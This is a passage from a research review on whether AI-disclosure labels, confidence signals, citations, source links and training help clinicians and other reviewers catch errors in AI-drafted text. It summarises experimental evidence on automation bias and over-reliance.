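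The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the physicians' higher accuracy is not evidence that the AI label improved checking. They gave their diagnosis by saying whether they agreed with the advice, and the advice was always right, so every agreement counted as an accurate diagnosis. If the label made them more willing to agree, their scores would rise even without closer examination of the X-rays. With wrong advice, the same willingness would have lowered their scores. The higher accuracy could even be a sign of greater reliance on AI.

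Gaube and colleagues also point out that physicians in the first study had seen their adviser make mistakes. On comparable cases with correct advice, those physicians rated the AI's advice 4.96 on average, while physicians in the second study rated it 5.28. Ratings of the radiologist's advice hardly differed between the studies (5.28 and 5.26). People may forgive a human adviser's errors more readily than an AI's. If so, the effect of a label depends partly on how the tool has performed recently.

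The label in the second study described the AI as well trained and as accurate as experts in the field, which is closer to an endorsement than to the usual "AI-generated" line at the bottom of a draft.

### Experiments in which reviewers caught more errors

Few recent clinical experiments vary whether reviewers are told that AI was used and also count errors. The clearest is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In this study, four radiologists at a French hospital acted as second readers for 220 women and saw the boxes the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. The first reader was an AI system in a random half of cases and a radiologist in the other half. Separately, the researchers chose at random whether to reveal which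 it was.

With disclosure, second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% without it. The published test statistic is consistent with 84 and 60 corrections in 440 cases each, so these percentages are shares of all cases, not of errors. Disclosure was also associated with higher odds of a correct final decision, which suggests that the second readers were not just overruling more first reads indiscriminately.

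This is real evidence that knowing the source can help, but it has several weaknesses:

- The abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was AI, while the results section describes the effect of knowing the first reader's identity in general. Some of the benefit may come from cases in which the first reader was a radiologist.
- The second readers had trained on ten sample cases and read a page about the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. The experiment therefore tested disclosure to people who already knew what might go wrong.
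- All four worked at one centre, and cancer was far more common among the 220 women than in ordinary screening, which may have made the readers more alert.
- One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI system.

The second readers were also better at removing false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Across all conditions, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. A box around each false alarm showed them where to look, but nothing marked the missed cancers. Similarly, when an AI scribe leaves a fact out of a note, the reviewer has no sentence to check.

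One likely reason disclosure helped here but not in the chest X-ray experiment is that it gave radiologists useful information. The AI often mistook harmless calcium deposits for cancer, and a radiologist who knew this could look at its boxes with that error in mind. In the X-ray experiment, human experts had written the wrong advice under both labels, so the label gave no clue to the kind of mistake. That design isolates the effect of the word "AI", but it removes much of what makes a true label useful.

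*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 28 programmers, mostly students, three small programs containing 12 bugs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written the faulty parts, but only half the participants knew this. Those who knew fixed an average of 57.7% of the bugs (about seven), compared with 44.6% (about five) for the others. The group that knew did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

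Participants who were told that AI wrote the code also reported greater effort, and eye-tracking showed that they spent about 23% longer looking closely at the screen. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised AI wrote it. Some participants said they would concentrate on the logic of AI code because they expected AI to get details such as syntax right.

The study is small, and closer scrutiny may not explain the whole difference, because participants could use Copilot to make repairs and the informed group tended to use it more. Participants also had 20 minutes for each program, an explicit instruction to find and fix problems, and the option of running the code, none of which a consultant has when reading a referral letter.

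In both experiments, the reviewers were looking at someone else's work and could not easily have known its source, so they resemble the consultant more than the GP who approves the draft. A direct test for clinical documents would be simple to design. In a study at NYU Langone, residents edited hospital summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. Researchers could repeat that study with planted errors, tell half the residents which summaries AI had written, and compare how many errors each half removed.

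### A larger study that measured ratings

The largest of the code experiments found no effect, but it did not measure how many bugs reviewers found. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. A line in the description said whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers also varied whether the supposed author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

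At a company where 98% of participants used AI to write code themselves, the AI label made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author's competence. They did rate code from a junior author lower than identical code from a senior one, so information about the author affected their ratings.

Three of the four pieces of code contained a total of eight seeded bugs. The researchers could have used these to measure how well the reviewers checked the code, but instead they reported ratings, a hiring recommendation and the number of comments. The label did not change the number of comments, but a reviewer can leave five comments about variable names and still miss a serious bug. Some participants left no comments on faulty code, and the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

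It is also unclear how many engineers noticed the label. Of the reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label stated that the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the label stated that the author had not. At least some engineers had therefore read the label, but nobody tested whether each participant had. The study is good evidence that disclosing AI use need not damage a colleague's reputation, but it provides little evidence on whether labels help reviewers find errors.

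### Why lower trust among patients is a different matter

In most experiments with patients and the public, people liked a text slightly less when it was labelled as AI-generated. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, who read replies to invented messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers varied both the actual and the stated author of each reply.

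Respondents preferred AI-written replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply named AI as the author than when it named a human. Replies with no named author scored about as well as those attributed to a human, which suggests patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similar penalty in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read identical medical advice labelled as coming from a physician, AI, or a physician working with AI. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow it. A physician's involvement did not remove the penalty, although English carers in the study of Alex's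 assessment rated a reviewed AI summary far above an unreviewed one.

These experiments don't show that labels would make staff check better. Physicians had reviewed the advice for accuracy in both sets of experiments, so participants had no planted errors to find. If a label makes a patient less willing to follow good advice, that is closer to under-reliance than to careful checking. Patients also gave only an overall impression of a message, whereas a nurse approving a draft has to notice a single wrong dose.

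A label could still help patients protect themselves. Someone who knows AI drafted their clinic letter might read it more carefully and spot a diagnosis they never had. The surveys did not test this, and a label would help only patients who read their records.

### Why a plain label may do little

A plain "AI-generated" label is least useful where AI is most common. If an AI scribe drafts every note in a clinic, they all carry the same label, so staff cannot use it to decide which notes need more attention. Suppose a clinic labels 1,000 drafts, 70 of which contain a serious error, and staff respond to the label by checking each draft for an extra 30 seconds. They would spend more than eight hours on extra checking, but only 35 minutes of that on the faulty drafts. Even then, they would not know from the label which sentence to check. Case-specific signals, such as a warning on one doubtful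 statement, are meant to solve this problem.

Staff may also stop noticing a label they see dozens of times a day. Hospitals have long had this problem with drug alerts, which clinicians learn to click past when most do not matter. The evidence that this happens with AI labels is indirect, because none of the experiments described here followed readers through weeks of ordinary work.

In Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with a label stating their origin. The labels drew attention early. When there was a label, people looked at more points but spent less time on each, and they did not look for longer overall. A label can therefore attract attention without producing more scrutiny, at least for pictures of faces.

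The other study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), showed a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. A label saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not change support for the policy. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. This is consistent with labels having less effect as people become familiar with AI, although reading one explanation is very different from seeing the same label every day for a year.

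Employers could test for habituation directly. A hospital could show the label to a random half of its staff for six months, occasionally plant errors in the drafts both groups review, and see whether any early difference in how many errors each group catches disappears.

### Why staff may hide their use of AI

When staff have to add labels themselves, the labels also depend on their honesty, and admitting AI use can harm their reputation. Butler and colleagues summarise thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who did not, even when they had used it only for proofreading. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent. This penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

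A social worker who labels an AI-drafted assessment may therefore look less capable than a colleague who used the same tool without saying so. Some British social workers already seem to hide their use of AI from employers, and they are unlikely to be found out because people rarely recognise AI text.

Missing labels can mislead readers when other items are labelled. Mitrevska and colleagues describe research on the "implied truth effect", in which people find unmarked items more credible when other items carry a warning. If a council labels most of its AI-drafted records, a judge may reasonably assume that an unlabelled one is a social worker's own account. Readers would then place more trust in AI-drafted records from staff who don't disclose their AI use than in those from staff who do.

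Software can remove the temptation by adding the label automatically. This works for an AI scribe that the employer provides, but not for text pasted in from a chatbot on someone's own phone. Automatic labelling also needs a rule for when editing removes the label. A label that stays on a note after a doctor has almost entirely rewritten it misleads readers about who wrote it, but if any edit removes the label, a doctor can get rid of it by changing a comma.

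Softer wording might make disclosure more acceptable. The Duke researchers asked respondents to rank five statements, and a third gave the top rank to the one saying that the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". But this wording could describe anything from a spelling check to a complete draft, so a consultant who read it would not know whether to check the allergies again.

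The penalty for disclosing AI use may also fade even if the label's wording stays the same. The Microsoft engineers' average score for comfort with telling managers and colleagues that they used AI to write code was 6.17 out of 7. Staff in a workplace like that have less reason to hide AI use, but people may also give the label little thought.

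## Do confidence signals, citations and source links work better than a plain label?

A signal that varies between drafts can work better than a plain label, because staff can spend their time on the drafts most likely to be wrong. How much it helps depends on how accurate it is and on what staff do with the drafts it doesn't flag.

Suppose an AI tool writes 100 drafts and 8 contain an error. If all 100 carry the same plain label, each labelled draft has an 8% chance of being wrong. Now suppose software flags 75% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones. It flags 6 wrong drafts and about 9 right ones, so about 40% of the flagged drafts are wrong. Only 2 of the other 85 are wrong.

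The new risk is that staff check those 85 less carefully because they take a missing flag to mean the draft is safe. This risk matters more with real software, which is much worse at catching omissions than the software in the example. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models detect omissions best when they first list the facts in a consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive method of this kind flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. A more cautious method flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, but it also named the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to check.

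The table applies the more sensitive method's rates to the same 100 drafts and treats all eight errors as omissions. It assumes that staff normally miss two-thirds of errors, as physicians did in the MedStar simulation, and it uses a guess of 20% for the share they miss in flagged drafts.

| | Plain label | Signal in the example | Omission detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | None singled out | 15 | 9 |
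| Errors among unflagged drafts | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Errors missed if staff check unflagged drafts as usual | 5.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Errors missed if staff skip unflagged drafts | – | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Staff who read only the flagged drafts would miss fewer errors than with a plain label if they used the signal in the example, but slightly more if they used the omission detector. An employer therefore needs to know how accurate the flags are on its own notes. Published figures are not enough, because the study's detection thresholds worked on its test set but not on notes from commercial AI scribes.

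The table also assumes that people review flagged text more carefully, and there is little evidence for this. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags likely errors and omissions in medical summaries. When three clinicians reviewed summaries with its help, the share of true omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this counts every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician responded. The clinicians, all co-authors of the study, edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates.

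### A traffic light on diagnostic advice

The most direct test of a case-specific signal is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

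Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, since the team's earlier trial found a 14-point gap between AI-trained physicians given flawed advice and those given sound advice. The true benefit could range from very small to nearly as large as that gap.

The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light, because the treatment group saw both and no group saw only one. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it is close to a plain label with a number attached. If it produced most of the benefit, a hospital could add that one line to the screen and avoid running several models on every recommendation to produce the traffic light. If the traffic light produced most of the benefit, the line might help very little. Adding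 two groups, each shown only one cue, would separate the effects.

It is also unclear what happens when the light is wrong. The overall result combines sound and flawed recommendations, so a benefit in most cases could hide harm in the few where a reassuring light accompanied bad advice. According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was green only if all three models were 100% confident, red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and orange in between. The strict rule for green should make false reassurance rare. The researchers also planned to compare results by colour, although six vignettes provide few examples of each.

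The light may be less accurate in ordinary use. One of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors, but in a clinic GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and it might give them the same confidence ratings as its correct answers. The other two models could also miss some of the same mistakes.

Confidence scores have the same weakness. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that neural networks are often highly confident in wrong answers. In its own question-answering study, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

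People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. They improved with practice, even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they can learn this only if they find out whether the AI was right, and a GP who approves a note may never hear that it was wrong.

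### Citations that appear to support the answer

Citations are meant to let readers check an answer against its source. Chanda and colleagues studied how physicians use citations from CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then links its answer to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which produced 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

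Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer when first wrong | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
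| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They kept it in the other 8 (34.8%), but the confidence interval for that share is wide, from 17% to 53%, because the group is so small.

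The researchers did not randomise perceived support, so the table cannot establish that citations caused physicians to switch. Physicians who were unsure of their own answer might have been more likely both to see support in a citation and to change their mind. CORA's more plausible mistakes may also have come with more convincing passages. And because physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, some "supportive" ratings may have come from physicians the answer had already persuaded.

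No group saw CORA's answers without citations either, so the study cannot show whether wrong answers are more dangerous with citations than without them. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were randomly selected. This suggests that the mere presence of a citation can persuade people, but the participants were not experts and the experiment measured trust, not decisions.

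Physicians were generally right to take supportive citations seriously. When they saw support and only one of the two, physician or CORA, had the right answer, it was CORA in 121 of 144 decisions (84%). When they saw no support, it was CORA in 50 of 75 (67%). Advice to distrust citations in general would therefore have led to more wrong answers than it prevented.

A passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. This would help if the software could reliably make that distinction, but a system that misinterprets a guideline may also be wrong about whether the guideline supports its answer.

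The study made physicians examine the citations more thoroughly than many would in a clinic. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. They also could not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, whereas in ordinary use a doctor might see the name of a respected guideline and never open the link.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

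A system can hide doubtful output instead of marking it, and leave the decision to the clinician. This is called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested it with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. An AI system made a separate prediction for each condition.

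Every clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. A randomly chosen 125 saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm. The table covers only the conditions with such predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
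| Treated when treatment was unnecessary | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was necessary | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated almost all the additional unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the additional missed treatment. This is a poor tradeoff in respiratory failure, where Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

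When the AI did not mention a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that an omission did not mean this. Or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. Staff may similarly assume that a draft with no flags has no errors.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians when the AI withholds a prediction. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld a prediction than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used one, it was only 2 points higher. But the experienced group included proportionally more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

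The experiment probably overstates how well selective prediction would work in practice. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real system would have to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones.

### Which explanations help?

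The format of an explanation can affect how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

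Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis without an explanation and 2.5 points higher with a ranked list, but both differences could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a diagnosis without an explanation, they did so in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the rest of the text was sound.

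Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting only its first choice. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for these differences in accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

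The ranked list is the greater worry. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. A list of five can look complete, so a doctor may stop looking for a sixth possibility. Hospitals could easily choose this format because it resembles the list of alternatives that doctors learn to write themselves. However, the radiologists recorded no answers before seeing the advice, so we cannot tell how many would have made the same mistake without it. The AI was also wrong about different cases in different formats.

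Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring what they do with it. The radiologists in Spitzer's study found all three formats about equally helpful. In the ranking study by Yan and colleagues, physicians who preferred the agentic model's reasoning on a case ranked that model's final answer first only 57.7% of the time.

### Links from a draft to its source

A source link takes the reader from a statement in a draft to the passage that supports it. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links for individual phrases. Readers saw an AI summary beside the original medical note, and when they pointed at a phrase, the software highlighted the matching passage.

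Twenty-one people took part, most of them from a patient advisory council, and 20 finished. When the notes' summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, participants answered 70% of questions correctly with links and 12.5% without, and they also worked faster with links. When the summaries were accurate, they answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

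This is direct evidence that source links can help people overcome an error in a summary, but it comes from only about 40 answers with links and 40 without. The questions also directed readers to the faulty passages, whereas a doctor approving a discharge letter must decide without such prompts which sentences to check.

Links might also expose omissions. In this system, the reader can hold down a key to highlight every part of the note that the summary covers, so the parts it leaves out stay unhighlighted. The researchers did not test this use, because all the errors in the summaries were contradictions or unsupported additions.

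The evidence from clinicians concerns usability. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, showed 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors a summary in which every sentence linked to the matching sentence in the original note. Participants gave the system an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and some said it would save time. But the researchers did not measure how fast participants checked statements or how many errors they caught. All three researchers hold equity in the company that developed the product.

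Links can be wrong. When clinical experts checked 159 of the links in *Traceable Text*, they judged 129 completely correct and 12 incorrect, with minor differences of meaning in the rest. The system that Parambath and colleagues tested links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note, and marks the match as verified if the similarity is high enough. But similar sentences can contradict each other, as "null demyelination" and "demyelination" do. A doctor who opened the link would see the difference, but might not open it if the software had already marked the sentence as verified.

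An AI scribe's source is the conversation, so source links work only if the employer keeps the recording or transcript. A transcript may also contain a mishearing, and then the draft will match its source but both will be wrong.

### Recording which words came from an AI

A source link shows what supports a statement but not who wrote it. Proposals such as "Tracing the Pen" would record which words in a health record came from an AI. This tracking could distinguish between text an AI wrote, text an AI suggested and a person approved, and text a person wrote with some AI help.

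This would avoid a problem with whole-document labels, which either stay on a note that a doctor has rewritten or disappear after a trivial edit. A consultant could see that the GP had typed the sentence about allergies and left the rest of the letter as the AI drafted it. Someone reading a later summary could also check whether two mentions of heart failure came from two clinicians or from one AI suggestion that a second system had reworded.

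Tracing which text the AI wrote reveals little about how well anyone checked it. A doctor who compares an AI sentence with the test results and leaves it unchanged produces the same record as a doctor who never reads it. Authorship tracing is still largely a proposal, and no experiments show whether it helps readers catch more errors or check records faster.

Some lawyers would keep much of this information out of the clinical note. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn accepts that prompts and confidence scores may be useful to auditors but warns that they can make the note less clear, and that keeping too much creates litigation risks. Shah would put clinician-reviewed content in the record, apply a retention policy to drafts, and store system logs and confidence scores separately.

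It is sensible to keep prompts and raw scores in a technical log, because they would mostly distract a doctor on a ward. The case is weaker for source links and authorship, which the next reader needs when deciding whether to trust a sentence. Software could keep the note clean by hiding both until someone clicks on the text. If they are only in the log, a consultant who doubts an allergy entry will have no practical way to see them.

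## Does training reduce over-reliance?

Training can change how people handle AI output, but there is little evidence that it helps licensed professionals catch more errors. Most studies comparing trained and untrained people tested school pupils or university students within minutes or days of the lesson. In one randomised study, a short lesson made students reject more correct advice without significantly reducing how often they accepted wrong advice.

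### Four kinds of training

"Training" can mean at least four things, each of which relies on a different mechanism.

General AI literacy training teaches staff how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. It aims to correct their expectations. A nurse who knows that a chatbot can invent a dose has a reason to look the dose up. But the lesson, like a plain label, applies equally to every draft, so it does not help the nurse decide which sentence to check.

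Training on one tool's known failures is more specific. If GPs learn that their AI scribe sometimes drops the word "no", they can check the negative findings in each note against what they remember. This helps only if the tool's errors follow a pattern and someone has found it.

In seeded-error practice, staff check AI output that contains deliberate mistakes and are then shown which ones they missed. They seldom get this feedback at work. The practice could make them better at searching a draft for mistakes. It could also make them less sure of their own checking, which may be just as useful.

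Staff don't need to know about AI to adopt working habits. For example, a doctor can form an independent diagnosis and write it down before seeing the AI's, then look again if the two disagree.

### What the Pakistani trial shows about training

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Those given flawed advice still scored 14 points lower than those given sound advice.

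The course was clearly not enough to protect the physicians, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell how large the gap would have been without the course. It might have been 25 points, or 14, or even less if the lessons on prompts made physicians more willing to consult the chatbot. Even a perfect course would probably not have closed the gap, because part of it reflects the loss of good advice.

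Related trials have the same limitation, because all their participants had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians, and Qazi and colleagues tested their traffic-light system on 72.

A better trial would randomly assign half the physicians to take the course before the test and half to take it afterwards. Both groups would record their own answers before seeing the same mixture of sound and flawed advice, so that researchers could compare both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A course that raised relative self-reliance by lowering relative AI reliance might not benefit patients overall.

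### Does general AI literacy help?

That trade-off appeared in the randomised study of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). One group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the other read only a brief introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

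The students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. At face value, these averages mean that they rejected about five additional right recommendations for every two additional wrong ones.

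The study had only 36 students, so it can't rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. But it does show why scepticism alone may achieve little. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong recommendation 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A doctor who distrusts a suggested diagnosis similarly needs a way to find a better one.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin that reduced over-reliance by warning participants that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel, who found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

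A longer, more practical lesson also had encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop covered how language models fail, then had pupils practise predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

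Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers more accurately and had modestly higher final scores. The workshop seems to have made them more selective, not just more suspicious, because they were not significantly more likely to reject good prompts.

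However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. And a professional reviewing a clinical note usually has to find a false or missing fact, which is a different skill from noticing that a question to a chatbot was too vague.

The evidence from professionals is mostly correlational. Puppart and Aru describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But clinicians who know machine learning well may differ in many other ways, and choosing the recommended treatment is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong.

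*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Those with training in AI governance were more likely to use the system according to procedure, but the association was not statistically significant after weighting. Following procedure also doesn't rule out over-reliance, because a nurse can do so and still accept a false reassurance from the system.

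Experience may protect people from over-reliance more than a short course does. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.3% among qualified radiographers and 9.6% among students. Years of practice make radiographers better at reading X-rays on their own, and a lesson about AI cannot replace that practice.

### Does it help to know how a tool fails?

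Knowing where a tool fails helps most when the person can do better in those cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) taught people where an AI was likely to be wrong. On an image task, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone, and people using the AI without instruction were right 77.2% of the time. The lesson raised accuracy by 5.4%, while a comparison lesson without the same insights into the AI's failures produced no significant gain. On a question-answering task where the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, the lesson had no effect on accuracy.

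The closest clinical study, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), gave 20 Dutch radiologists a tutorial on software that finds lung nodules. The tutorial used three scans to illustrate obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Some radiologists only read the explanations, while others also answered four questions and received feedback. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

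Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the software. The radiologists then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's recommendations. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, and the rate of changes did not differ significantly between the two tutorials. This rate is a poor measure of over-reliance, because it counts changes that follow correct recommendations as well as those that follow wrong ones.

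Even one sentence about a tool's error rate may help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An AI system recommended a classification for each of 60 images and was wrong on 10, all showing the same type of sample. The students then classified more images without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

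| What students were told about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal | Students' estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |

The only statistically significant difference was between the first and last groups, in the second half of the session with the AI. Students who knew that 20% of the recommendations were wrong stayed cautious, while those who had no warning followed the AI more and more. The warning did not make students less accurate when the AI was right, perhaps because they could see the correct answer in the image. In a later experiment, students who received a more general warning still made more errors with the AI than students who worked without it.

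Urging people to be sceptical seems to work less well. TRR 318, a research programme at Paderborn University, reports experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over the session. Encouraging distrust did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Employers would probably do better to tell staff how often and in which cases a tool is wrong than to tell them not to trust it.

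### Knowledge and confidence are poor measures

The students who received no accuracy information estimated the AI's 17% error rate most accurately, but they also followed its wrong recommendations most often. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but often failed to act on this when they faced a particular mistake.

A quiz at the end of a course can miss this gap between what people know and what they do, and a questionnaire about confidence is worse. The Estonian students who read the longer text reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did.

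Studies of health professionals often use this kind of self-assessment. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, a study of medical students, measures literacy by asking them how far they agree with statements such as "I can identify potential biases in the data used by the AI model", so students who overestimate their ability would get a high score. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A course that made reviewers more confident but no better at catching errors could therefore make them more careless.

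### Practice at finding errors

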